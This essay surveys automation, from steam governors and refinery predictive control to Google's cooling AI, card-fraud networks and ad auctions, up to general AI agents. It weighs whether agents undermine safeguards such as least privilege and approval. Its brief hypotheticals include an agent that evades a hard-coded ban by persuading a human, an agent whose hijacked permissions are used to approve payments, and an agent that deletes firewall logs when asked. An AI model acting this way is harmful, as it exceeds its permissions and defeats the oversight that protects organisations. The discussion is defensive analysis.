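# From narrow automation to AI agents that operate general software: the historical record and what is new

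## Automation, controllers and agents: the terms and a worked comparison

Automation is machinery or software that carries out a process with less human intervention, using criteria that people set beforehand or that a program learned from data. James Watt put a governor on a steam engine in 1788 to steady its speed, and in 1959 Texaco's refinery at Port Arthur became the first chemical plant to use digital control. Machine learning now runs parts of factories, banks, advertising systems and data centres. Nearly all of this is narrow automation, in which each system has one task and its designers fixed its inputs and permitted actions. In the 2020s AI companies began to sell broader systems called agents, which take a goal in ordinary language and operate browsers, email, code and business software to reach it. Engineers, security agencies and AI researchers disagree about whether such agents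 raise new safety problems or only enlarge old ones.

### The terms

Some definitions of automation are very broad. Sheridan, in *Automation*, counts everything that machines and computers can do for people faster, more accurately and more efficiently than people could themselves, which would include a pocket calculator. The narrower definition above requires a process that runs with less intervention, a simple example being a boiler that keeps a house at 19 degrees.

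The thermostat in that house is a *controller*, the part of an automated system that reads measurements and chooses the next action. It compares the room's temperature with the dial setting and switches the boiler on or off. A *learned controller* does the same job, but its rule for choosing actions comes from data rather than from an engineer. An example is a cooling program that learns how to set fan speeds from a year of a building's sensor logs.

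A system's *action space* is the set of actions it is able to take. The thermostat has two. Its *operating envelope* is the conditions and limits within which people have tested it and approved it for use. An autopilot, for example, may be approved to land only in crosswinds up to a stated speed. The same autopilot may still be able to attempt a landing in a gale, outside its operating envelope.

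A *permission* is a right to read, change or run something, and other software enforces it. A bookkeeper's login that opens the ledger but not the payroll carries a set of permissions. Security engineers try to give each program only the permissions its task needs, a rule they call least privilege.

In *supervisory control*, a person watches an automated system and steps in when needed. In an MIT laboratory in the late 1970s, an operator could teach a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, start the sequence with one button, and take over at any moment by pulling the control stick. Engineers who used the term then were thinking of a machine that made its own decisions only for short periods and under restricted conditions.

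A *general agent* is an AI system that takes a goal in ordinary language and chooses its own steps across many software tools. If someone asks it to find a room for forty people in May and invite them, the agent chooses which websites to use and how to word the emails. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, see no clear line between agents and other AI systems. They propose degrees of "agenticness", which depend on how complex the goal and surroundings are, how well the system adapts to the unexpected, and how far it can run without human help.

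### The agent loop

A general agent is built around a language model, which only produces text. A surrounding program, which developers call the harness, turns some of that text into actions. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, Bolin (2026) explains how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of the permissions and the current folder, and the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a request to run a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. In Bolin's example, a user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. The model requests a command that prints the file, the harness adds the file's contents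 to the prompt, and the cycle continues until the model produces a message about the finished diagram.

Anthropic's *Building effective agents* describes agents as typically just language models that use tools in a loop, with feedback from their surroundings. It notes that developers often add a stopping condition, such as a maximum number of rounds.

Some of Codex's implementation details still matter for safety. One turn can include hundreds of tool calls, and a model can take in only a limited length of text at once. When the record grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so late in a long task the model works from a condensed account of earlier steps. Codex runs its own command-line tool inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the machine, but tools that a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. Whatever a tool returns also goes into the same prompt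 as the user's request.

### One invoice, three systems

Suppose a supplier emails a company an invoice for £4,800.00.

In the oldest arrangement, a script opens the invoice attachment, copies the supplier's number, the amount and the due date into three fixed fields of the accounting system, and puts the payment in tonight's batch. A programmer chose every step, and the script can access only one mail folder and those three fields. Its worst single error is probably a misread amount. If the supplier leaves out the decimal point, the company pays £480,000. That is a serious error, but the money has gone to a known supplier whose bank details were already on file, and a programmer can reproduce the fault exactly and fix it.

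Developers train a learned fraud model on past invoices, some of them fraudulent, and it then gives each new invoice a score between 0 and 1. Nobody wrote the rule that produces the score, but a programmer decided that other software would hold any invoice scoring above, say, 0.8 for a clerk and release the rest. The model only reads the invoice and outputs a number. Even combined with the threshold, it has an action space of two, hold or release. At worst, it gives a forged invoice a low score and the company loses the amount on that invoice.

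A general agent doing the same job has email, a browser and the accounting system. A manager types, "Sort out this week's invoices and pay what's due." The £4,800 invoice carries new bank details. The agent might search old emails for an explanation, look at the supplier's website, write to the supplier, update the supplier's record, or pay. The model chooses among these as it goes, rather than following a sequence someone wrote down. It can use any website and whatever its logins give it access to, which here means the company's correspondence, supplier records and money. The worst single error is also different in kind. If the new bank details came from a fraudster and the agent saves them in the supplier's record, this payment and every later one will go to the wrong account until somebody notices.

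The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), a guide it wrote with five agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a similar hypothetical case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to finance, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it installs the agent. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, gains the agent's permissions, changes contracts and approves payments. This triggers no alerts, and the logs look legitimate because every action ran under a trusted identity.

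The size of the worst error depends heavily on the agent's permissions, so a company can reduce it without changing the model. If the agent can draft payments but not release them, no money is lost to a false bank account unless a person approves the transfer. Shavit and colleagues recommend such approval for large, irreversible transactions. They also warn that it works less well when the person lacks the context to understand a request or has too many requests to spend much time on each.

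### Four changes that people run together

The agent differs from the script in at least four ways, and any of them can occur without the others.

Giving an agent more tools enlarges its action space. Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish this from autonomy, which they define as how far an agent's design lets it operate without its user. In their example, an agent that can use only a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has a great deal of autonomy, despite its small action space. An agent that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback has a large action space and little autonomy.

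The agent also chooses its own steps. Anthropic uses this to distinguish agents, in which the model directs the process, from workflows, in which programmers set the path through models and tools. An invoice workflow could have access to the same email, browser and accounting software as the agent but use them in a fixed order. Workflows are more predictable, and Anthropic recommends them for well-defined tasks. Agents suit problems where nobody can predict how many steps a task will take.

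Instructions in ordinary language leave things out. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and finds that it has bought an expensive plane ticket to Japan. Ordinary language also lets users add extra requests. In another hypothetical case, from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, a malicious employee asks a software-update agent to install a security patch on all machines and also to clean up the firewall logs. The agent has broad write access, so it does both. The employee could not have made the second request through a form with only an "install patch" button.

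The last change is that agents run for longer without a check. Payroll programs have run unattended overnight for decades, but an agent running unattended may take steps that nobody has seen before. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the median turn in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent act without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

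Anthropic interprets this as a sign of active monitoring, in which users have moved from approving each action to stepping in when something goes wrong. This is supervisory control. In 17% of cases, people interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The data come from one company's product, which people use mostly for programming, and a count of interruptions cannot show how many bad actions users missed.

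### Levels of automation

Engineers have tried for half a century to put such arrangements on a scale. The best-known attempt comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Their ten levels run roughly as follows:

1. The person does the whole job up to the point of handing it to the computer to carry out.
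2. The computer helps by working out the options.
3. The computer works out the options and suggests one, which the person need not follow.
4. The computer selects an action, and the person may or may not do it.
5. The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. The computer selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it.
7. The computer does the whole job and always reports what it did.
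8. The computer does the whole job and reports only if the person asks.
9. The computer does the whole job and reports only if its own criteria call for a report.
10. The computer determines whether to do the job at all and, if it does it, whether to report.

The scale caught on so widely that Sheridan later expressed surprise at how seriously people took it. Critics objected that a single ladder doesn't show which part of the work the machine does. In 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens split automation into four stages (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can have its own level. The fraud model, for instance, does a great deal of analysis but doesn't carry out any actions.

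Feng and colleagues define their five levels for AI agents by the role left to the user. They keep the model, the tools and the request (in their example, for a research report) constant and vary only the agent's design. An *operator* plans the work, while the agent suggests searches or completes lines of code. A *collaborator* shares the planning with the agent and can take over its part at any time. A *consultant* cannot take over but comments, answers questions and asks for changes. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or is about to do something consequential. An *observer* can read a log and use an emergency off-switch.

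Their main claim is that developers choose how autonomous a system is, and that autonomy does not simply follow from capability. One commercial product, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, partly supports this, since *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) places it anywhere from the second level to the fourth.

Both scales measure how much control a person keeps, not how dangerous the system is. Danger also depends on what the system can access and whether anyone could have listed its steps beforehand. For example, the invoice script that pays overnight and leaves a log is at Sheridan and Verplank's level 7 or 8. A general agent that stops for approval before every payment is at level 5, although it can read the company's mail and rewrite its supplier records.

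### A test for what is new

Automated systems keep getting larger and faster, and existing safeguards can often be extended to cover them. A change is *substantive* if a safeguard that worked for the earlier system fails because an assumption behind it no longer holds.

A permission review on installation day rests on the assumption that a program will use its rights next month much as it does today. That is true of the invoice script but false of the agent, so for this safeguard the change is substantive. Even so, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners want a remedy that any security engineer would recognise, which is a fresh check at each action.

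Hard-coded bans are harder to carry over from scripts to agents. Blocking a script's payment function prevents payment because the script has no other way to pay. Shavit and colleagues point out that an agent might get around such a ban with an action it is allowed to take, such as emailing a human to persuade them to do the forbidden thing. But a login without access to the payroll database still prevents the agent from opening it, whatever order the agent makes its calls in.

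People who accept this test can still disagree about its results. The Australian guidance advises organisations to handle agents within established cyber security frameworks, but it also warns that governance mechanisms made for human actors do not always carry over to autonomous agents. Some people argue that established engineering is enough, because least privilege, testing, monitoring and approval will contain agents as they contained earlier automation, provided that people apply them. Others argue that general agents are a new kind of hazard, because a system that picks its own steps and takes its instructions from text undermines the assumptions behind those controls. A third view is that human supervision was already failing under narrow automation, so agents mostly inherit this problem rather than create it.

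## Learned control in factories, aircraft and data centres

Since the 1970s, refineries have used software that predicts how a process will behave and adjusts it every minute or so. Engineers keep this software safe mainly by limiting what it can adjust and by installing separate equipment that can stop the process. Google later took a similar approach when it gave neural networks control of the cooling in its data centres. A fatal aircraft crash in 1967 had already exposed some of the limits of this approach.

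### Model predictive control

The refinery method is called model predictive control. As Qin and Badgwell (2003), in *A survey of industrial model predictive control technology*, describe it, the controller repeats a short cycle:

1. It reads the current measurements and uses a model of the process to predict what will happen over a fixed stretch of time, the prediction horizon.
2. It searches for the sequence of adjustments with the lowest cost over that horizon, subject to limits on valves, temperatures and so on.
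3. It carries out only the first adjustment in the sequence.
4. At the next interval it takes new measurements and does the whole calculation again.

The cost is a single number that adds up everything the engineers would like to avoid. For a process with one measured output and one adjustable input, a common version is:

$$J=\sum_{j=1}^{P}\left(Q\,e_j^2+T\,s_j^2\right)+\sum_{j=0}^{M-1}\left(R\,d_j^2+S\,m_j^2\right)$$

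*P* is the number of intervals in the prediction horizon and *M* is the number of adjustments the controller plans. At each interval, *e* is the gap between the predicted output and the desired one, and *s* is how far the output would overrun a soft limit, meaning one that the controller may break with a penalty. *d* is the gap between the input and its preferred resting value, and *m* is the size of the adjustment. The weights *Q*, *T*, *R* and *S* set how much each of these matters. Hard limits, such as the full travel of a valve, are not in the sum because the controller rules out any plan that breaks one.

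Suppose a tank of liquid is at 64°C and should be at 70°C. Each unit of extra heating warms it by one degree a minute, and the extra heating is currently at zero. The controller plans two minutes ahead, with *Q* and *S* set to 1 and the other weights to 0. Applying six units in the first minute and none in the second would bring the tank to 70°C after one minute, but the two changes in heating would each add a penalty of 36, for a total of 72. Two units in both minutes would give a total penalty of 24. The plan with the lowest penalty is three units in both minutes, which takes the tank to 67°C and then 70°C. Its penalty is 18 (9 for the remaining gap after one minute and 9 for the one change in heating). If the heater could supply only two units, the best plan would be two units in both minutes.

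The controller now sets the heating to three units and waits a minute. Suppose cold liquid flows in and the tank reaches only 66°C. The controller discards the rest of its plan, solves the problem again from 66°C and gets 2.75 units. If the tank had reached 67°C as predicted, the answer would have been 2.25. Both are below the three units in the original plan because the calculation now extends one minute further ahead and starts to reduce the heating before the tank reaches the target.

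Engineers usually get the model from data, by disturbing the plant on purpose. They step each input up and down 8 to 15 times and fit equations to the response. The test can run day and night for 5 to 15 days. People still write the cost function and the limits by hand.

In a survey that Qin and Badgwell began in mid-1999, vendors reported more than 4,600 applications, over twice as many as five years earlier. Refining made up 67% of those that the vendors classified by industry. The count is rough because each vendor decided what counted as one application, and it leaves out systems that companies built for their own use. The largest application, in a plant making olefins (raw materials for plastics), had 603 measured outputs and 283 adjustable inputs. That is a large action space, but an engineer had listed every input in it.

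### The layers of a plant

Model predictive control is one of several control layers. The timings below come from Qin and Badgwell and describe a typical processing plant. The last row shows the separate safety system that hazardous plants add.

| Layer | When it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Plant-wide optimiser | Every day | Works out the most profitable steady operating point for each unit |
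| Unit optimiser | Every hour | Refines that operating point for one unit |
| Model predictive controller | Every minute | Moves the unit towards the operating point by changing set-points |
| Basic control loops | Every second | Move valves to hold each set-point |
| Safety shutdown | When a measurement crosses a trip limit | Cuts fuel, closes valves or stops machinery |

A set-point is a target value for the layer below, like the temperature set on a thermostat. The first four layers form a chain, with each passing targets down to the next. The shutdown system is outside the chain, and plants keep it physically and administratively separate so that the people who tune the optimiser aren't in charge of the trip limits.

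Suppose an optimiser keeps raising a furnace's temperature setpoint because hotter runs yield more product. The basic control loops will heat the furnace to each new setpoint. If a separate sensor detects that the furnace has reached the trip temperature, the shutdown system cuts the fuel. The optimiser has no connection that would let it raise this limit, and the shutdown works even if nobody understands why the optimiser raised the temperature. It relies on engineers having identified the dangerous condition in advance, on a sensor being able to measure it, and on stopping being safe.

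The layers above have their own, weaker protections. Some commercial controllers switch off if they lose a critical measurement. Qin and Badgwell found, however, that most products could detect a sensor that had failed completely but not one that had drifted while still giving plausible readings.

### Neural networks in industry

A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure sets by working through examples. In the 1990s Siemens had more than a hundred of them running around the clock to help control rolling mills, which press metal into sheets. In March 1994, *Neural networks* (Widrow, Rumelhart and Lehr, 1994) surveyed applications across industry, business and science.

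Neural networks were still rare in model predictive control. Of the applications that vendors reported to Qin and Badgwell, 49 (about 1%) used the two products built on neural networks. Nearly all the rest used linear equations.

Both products limited their reliance on the network, which was then a small part of the whole system. Pavilion Technologies trained one on a plant's historical records to learn how inputs and outputs relate once the process has settled, then set bounds on how strongly any input could appear to affect an output. Aspen Technology added a network to an ordinary linear model as a correction. Outside the range of their training data, networks of this type make predictions that stop responding to changes in the inputs, so a controller would calculate that moving a valve has no effect. Aspen's product therefore computed a confidence index as it ran. When the index fell,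 the software gradually turned the network off and used the linear model alone.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported on a system that advised data-centre operators on how to run their cooling. Its developers trained a group of neural networks to predict power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a building's total energy use to the energy its computers use. The training data were existing records from thousands of sensors, including temperatures, pump speeds and set-points. Two more groups of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, to check that the advice would not push the building past its operating limits.

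In tests on a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40% and the PUE overhead, the part of the ratio above 1, by 15%. A 15% cut in overhead would lower a PUE of 1.20 to 1.17. DeepMind published a chart of one typical day of testing, with the system's advice switched on and then off, which is fairly weak evidence for a long-run average.

The operators learned some new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more equipment. They also found that carrying out its advice took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether it could act by itself. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the resulting autonomous system. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system moved from about level 4 (advice) to about level 7 (action, with a report afterwards).

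Every five minutes the new system took a snapshot from thousands of sensors, predicted how combinations of actions would affect energy use, and picked the one that used the least energy while meeting the safety constraints. Google added eight safeguards. The software estimated its own uncertainty and discarded low-confidence actions. It checked the remaining actions against a list of constraints written by the operators, and the building's local control system checked the instructions again against its own constraints when they arrived. Other software continuously watched for violations, monitored the link between the cloud and the building, and switched the system to a neutral state if the AI broke a constraint. The changeover was gradual to avoid sudden changes to the equipment. The old rules stayed in place as a backup, and an operator could override the AI or leave AI control at any time.

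A refinery engineer in 1999 would have recognised most of this. The uncertainty check did much the same job as Aspen's confidence index. The local check tested instructions from the cloud against final limits that the optimiser could not change, using software that the neural networks had not trained and could not alter.

The improvement over the historical baseline rose from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. The 30% figure is lower than the 40% from 2016, but the earlier result came from tests at one site. The newer one was an average across several data centres, where Google had restricted the system to a narrower operating range. Comparison with a historical baseline also does not show how much of the gain came from other changes in the buildings.

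### Trials in ordinary buildings

Better evidence came from two sites that Google did not own. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of a related system, run with the building-controls supplier Trane Technologies at a university cooling plant and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and Trane's hand-written one alternated daily. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the complex. Trane had tuned its controller beforehand, so the savings might be larger compared with an average building's controller.

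The learned controller worked rather like model predictive control with neural networks as the model. Every five minutes it generated about 100,000 permitted combinations of 12 settings and predicted the energy use and side effects of each. It discarded those likely to break a constraint and usually chose the remaining one with the lowest predicted energy use. Sometimes it tried an option with less certain predictions to learn more.

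This resemblance has led to some disagreement over which systems count as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its own actions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) includes the two building trials but excludes Google's data centres, because it found no public primary source showing that the controller there was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres, which partly answers that doubt. The survey is right that two field experiments don't amount to a broad rollout.

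The trials showed that some limits on a controller are easier to enforce than others. The team ended up with 59 limits on the controller's actions and 24 on the sensor readings that followed. Software could guarantee the limits on actions by refusing forbidden settings. The controller had to predict the later readings, so it could keep them within limits only as far as its model was accurate. In practice, it met the limits on readings about as often as Trane's controller did.

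Even for a cooling plant, facility managers struggled to list every constraint in advance. They could look at a situation and say whether anything was wrong with it, but nobody had asked them to state their constraints so exactly before. Some of the rules they gave conflicted and left no permitted action, so the engineers had to go back and ask them which ones mattered.

The training data also caused problems because the old controller had followed fixed rules, so its records contained little variety. Networks trained on them often made predictions that did not depend on the proposed action. They predicted energy use well from the weather and the load, so they appeared accurate on an ordinary test but were useless for choosing settings. The team caught this by changing one setting at a time in the model and comparing the predicted effect with what cooling engineers expected. That kind of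 test is possible when a system has 12 settings whose effects are well understood.

### The crash of X-15 flight 3-65

A controller with a short list of permitted actions can still be dangerous. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that NASA and the US Air Force flew from 1959 to 1968. One of the three built, which had an adaptive flight controller called the MH-96, broke up in the air on 15 November 1967, killing its pilot, Major Michael Adams. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

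The MH-96 controller moved the aircraft's tail surfaces and, at high altitude, fired small control rockets. It adapted its gain, which is how far it moved a surface in response to a given error. A small movement has a strong effect in thick air, but even a large one does almost nothing near the edge of space. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) explains that the MH-96 kept raising its gain until the system began to oscillate on the verge of instability, then held the oscillation below a preset size. Engineers had written this rule by hand, so the MH-96 was not a learned controller in the full sense, although no one had chosen in advance the gain it would use at a particular moment.

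The control system worked well for most of its service life. NASA judged it highly reliable over 65 flights and found that it improved handling most during the return to the atmosphere, when conditions changed fastest. NASA also found that stray inputs could lower the gain at bad moments, and that the gain sometimes went too high in flight and made the aircraft's motions grow. Pilots generally didn't notice when an electronic part failed, because backup components masked the fault.

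According to Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the trouble on the last flight started outside the controller, in an experimental probe on the wingtip. One minute after launch, the probe's motor began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Nobody had required the probe to pass environmental tests, because it did not count as critical to flight. Adams reported warning lights for his computer and instruments, and later the loss of the pitch and roll dampers, which steady the aircraft. Ground control kept telling him that he was in good shape.

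Near the top of the climb the aircraft drifted off its heading. Adams switched to a separate stick that controlled the rockets directly, probably misread an instrument that had two display modes, and went into a spin at about Mach 5. He came out of the spin in an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began to oscillate, driving the control surfaces back and forth to the ends of their travel as fast as they would go. After another 17 seconds the aircraft started to break up.

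How much the controller contributed to this is still open to argument. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, attributes a large share to it. They simulated the aircraft and its controller with an 80% loss of effectiveness on one control surface, and got a similar drift, spin and oscillation. A modern adaptive controller recovered from the same fault. However, they worked from a transcript of the radio calls without the recorded flight data, and the 80% loss was an assumption that made the rest of the account fit. Their model also failed to reproduce Adams's recovery from the spin.

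Barshi and colleagues spread the blame more widely, and their account is more convincing because it follows the recorded events. They identify the untested probe as the hidden cause, and say the immediate cause was that neither the aircraft's design nor ground control alerted Adams. They think ground control could very likely have saved the flight by aborting it when the warnings appeared. But they also conclude that loads from the controller's oscillation destroyed the aircraft, and that Adams could probably have prevented this by switching off the MH-96, as he was supposed to do when he changed sticks.

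The controller made only permitted movements in those last seconds, but the limits on its actions did not govern the timing or force of those movements. The aircraft also lacked protections found in a chemical plant. A plant's shutdown system has its own sensors, whereas one electrical fault on the aircraft had upset both the controls and the instruments Adams needed to judge them. An aircraft diving upside down also has no neutral state, while Google's cooling system could hand over to the old rules and let the building run a little less efficiently.

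Engineers continued to work on adaptive control despite all this. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* notes that the adaptive controller for the Space Launch System, a large rocket, uses ideas from the X-15's.

### What the safety standards allow

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on equipment doing the right thing at the right moment. Its main international standard, IEC 61508, ranks safety functions by integrity level, from 1 to 4, and requires stricter evidence at each higher level. Its tables of software techniques advise against using artificial intelligence to correct faults at level 2 and above. That advice predates modern machine learning, and it fits a method of assurance in which engineers trace each requirement through the design to a test. Engineers cannot trace a requirement in the same way through the millions of adjustable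 numbers in a neural network.

A later technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), is more accommodating, though it offers guidance rather than requirements. It distinguishes AI that carries out a safety function from AI that runs alongside one, and classifies each technology by how far existing standards can cover it. Those standards may apply unchanged to a simple model that engineers can fully inspect. Other technologies need extra evidence, and for some no adequate method exists yet. The easiest case by far is AI that other equipment prevents from interfering with the safety function, such as an optimiser with an independent shutdown system.

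Security agencies take a similar position. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and other partners issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a guide to using AI with the computers that run physical equipment. The agencies advise plants to keep people responsible for safety decisions and not to let language models make them. They prefer that plants send data out for analysis rather than give an AI system standing access to the controls. They also want plants to be able to return to manual operation, which requires operators to retain the skill.

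### General agents on the factory floor

By 2026 general agents had entered manufacturing mostly as assistants. Zhang (2026), in *Agent Manufacturing*, cites a systematic survey of industrial systems built on large AI models, which found 75% of them at technology readiness levels 4 to 6 on a nine-point scale, roughly from a laboratory test to a demonstration in realistic conditions. Only 9.1% came with evidence oriented towards deployment. Most of the systems helped users, monitored equipment or suggested process improvements. Siemens, for example, sells assistants for industrial engineers, whose users include the steelmaker Thyssenkrupp. China's government wants 1,000 industrial agents by 2027, though the target gives little indication of how much control they will have.

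Zhang nonetheless expects agents to take over much of the work that planners and engineers do to coordinate production. Factories have used software agents for decades, but programmers fixed the messages they could exchange and the goals they could pursue. An agent representing a machine, for example, could bid for a job or decline it. Zhang calls this thin autonomy and argues that engineers made it safe by limiting the possible exchanges. A system built on a language model can propose kinds of steps its designers never listed, so Zhang thinks this method does not carry over. Some researchers are trying to combine the two approaches by having a language model plan and conventional certified software carry out the plan, but how to divide the work between them is unsettled.

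Zhang gives a hypothetical order for plastic housings for a medical device. One agent proposes a design, which a human engineer approves. Other agents choose the material, plan the machining and negotiate for time on the presses. The presses could keep all their current basic control loops and trip limits, which would still stop an overheating mould. But the shutdown system measures dangerous physical states, so it would not detect an error in the order itself, such as a plastic unsuitable for contact with patients. The temperature and pressure would be normal throughout. Using agents is therefore a substantive change for this kind of failure.

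## Learned decisions in banking, advertising and server management

By the early 1990s, learned systems were acting on other software as well as on valves and fans. Banks used them to stop suspicious card payments. Later, Google used them to choose advertisements and to set memory limits for programs in its data centres. The decisions came too fast for a person to approve each one, so engineers restricted what a system could output and compared its outputs with what happened afterwards.

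### Card fraud

In 1992 the San Diego company HNC launched Falcon, a neural network that scores card payments for fraud. It compared each transaction with a model of typical fraudulent spending and with the cardholder's own history, according to the Los Angeles Times' 1997 article *Weapons Technology Aids in War Against Credit Card Fraud*. Like the invoice model, the network produced only a score, and each bank decided whether a high score should block the payment or the whole account.

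The company that processed Visa payments for Spanish banks handled 500,000 to 1,000,000 operations a day, according to SIENA's *Fraud detection in credit card transactions*, a case study from a European programme that promoted neural networks. These volumes, which averaged up to about twelve operations a second, were too high for approval by hand.

Fraud is also rare, which makes false alarms the main difficulty. Brause, Langsdorf and Hepp, in *Neural Data Mining for Credit Card Fraud Detection*, give the rate as about one transaction in a thousand. At that rate, if a model checks a million payments, catches 80% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the genuine ones, it will flag 800 fraudulent payments and 9,990 genuine ones.

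*Credit Card Fraud Detection with a Neural-Network* (Ghosh and Reilly, 1994) tested a network on two months of account activity not used in training. The network detected roughly ten times as many fraudulent accounts as the existing hand-written rules, with a twentieth of the false positives. In the example above, that would mean flagging about 500 honest customers, fewer than the number of frauds. Ghosh and Reilly worked for Nestor, which sold the system, but Mellon Bank, which installed it, also reported large gains. The bank's investigators went from about one fraud case a week to four a day, according to American Banker's *Neural network proves potent ally in war against credit card fraud*.

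The same article reports that a flagged account at Mellon used to stay blocked for 11 days before an investigator was free to take the case, and that the new system cut the wait to two. A person therefore reviewed the block only after it had taken effect. *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection*, from FICO, describes how HNC's Falcon attached reasons to its scores, which gave analysts some help with such reviews. FICO now owns Falcon and says it protects more than 4 billion cards.

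A fraud model can err by approving a thief's payment or by declining a customer's. In an entry for the Analytics 50 awards run by Drexel LeBow, a US business school, FICO's chief analytics officer wrote that card issuers had begun to lose customers when they declined more payments. FICO responded to changing fraud patterns with a model that adjusted its own weights from recent cases in close to real time. A bank using this model was supervising a decision rule that could differ from the one it had tested a month earlier.

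### Advertising auctions

Google's search advertising system worked on a larger scale, making many billions of predictions a day, according to *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013). When someone typed a search, Google's software found the advertisements whose keywords matched it and ran an auction to decide which ones to show, in what order and at what price. The auction used each advertiser's bid and the predicted probability that the user would click on the advertisement.

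In the simplest kind of auction, software ranks advertisements by the bid multiplied by the predicted probability of a click. An advertiser who bids £2 for a click with a 1% chance offers 2p per display. A rival who bids 50p with a 6% chance offers 3p and wins. An error in the predicted probability therefore changes what people see and what companies pay.

The model itself was a simple one, logistic regression. Its inputs were features of the search and the advertisement, such as particular words. There were billions of possible features, though only a few hundred would apply to any one display. Each has a weight, and the model adds up the weights of those present and turns the total into a probability:

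$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot x}}$$

Here *x* lists which features are present and *w* holds their weights. Once the system knows whether the user clicked (*y* = 1) or not (*y* = 0), it corrects the weights. The basic correction is

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,(p-y)\,x$$

where *η* sets the size of the step. If the model predicted 5% and the user clicked, the weight of every feature present rises by 0.95*η*. If the user didn't click, it falls by 0.05*η*. Google used a more elaborate version that kept most weights at exactly zero to save memory.

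This arrangement meant that checking predictions took almost no extra work. The system predicted the result of each new display before learning from it, so live traffic served as a continuous test. Where predicted and actual click rates diverged, engineers applied a correction to the model's output. The model could output only a probability, and the auction's rules limited its effect.

### When a model changes its own data

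Several of the same engineers later wrote about what goes wrong in such systems in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015). "Technical debt" is a programmers' term for shortcuts that save time now but create more work later. The paper lists problems drawn from experience and doesn't count how often each occurs, but the mechanisms are easy to reproduce.

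A model can create a feedback loop by influencing the data it later learns from. Suppose two advertisements have equal bids, and people click on A 4% of the time and on B 5% of the time. The model starts with no click data, so the system shows each advertisement 100 times. By luck, A gets 6 clicks and B gets 3. The model now estimates 6% for A and 3% for B, so A wins every auction and the model gets no new data on B.

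After 10,000 more displays, A has about 406 clicks from 10,100 displays, and its estimate has settled at 4.0%. B's estimate is still 3% because the model has not shown B since, so the model will keep choosing A even though B is better. An engineer who compares predictions with clicks will find nothing wrong, because the predictions are almost exactly right for every advertisement the model shows.

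Sculley and colleagues suggest adding some randomness, or keeping part of the data out of the model's influence. If the system shows B in a random 5% of those 10,000 displays, B gets about 25 more clicks and its estimated click rate rises to 4.7%, above A's. The drawback is that the system has to show the advertisement with the lower estimate 500 times.

Feedback loops can also connect two systems built by teams that have no contact with each other. In one of the paper's examples, one model picks the products on a web page and another picks the reviews beside them. A change to either model alters what users click, and therefore the other model's training data, but neither team would see the connection in its own code.

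Dependencies between models cause similar trouble. Suppose a click model's predictions run 10% too high, and another team that uses them has learned to scale them down without telling the first team. When the first team corrects the error, the second team's predictions become too low. Sculley and colleagues call such users undeclared consumers. They also warn against leaving old experimental code in a live system, which contributed to a well-known automated trading failure.

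Their remedies are mostly ordinary engineering. They recommend that teams control who can read a model's output, delete inputs that add little, and watch for a gap between average predictions and average results. For systems that act, such as those that place bids or mark email as spam, they recommend *action limits*, which are broad caps on how much a system may do. When the system reaches a cap, it alerts a person. The cap works much like a trip limit in a chemical plant.

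### Software that manages software

IBM had proposed a more ambitious plan. In 2001 the company warned that computer systems were becoming too complex for people to install, tune and repair. Two IBM researchers, Kephart and Chess (2003), set out a remedy in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing*. The name comes from the autonomic nervous system, which regulates heartbeat and temperature without conscious attention. Administrators would set high-level goals, and the software would configure, optimise, repair and protect itself.

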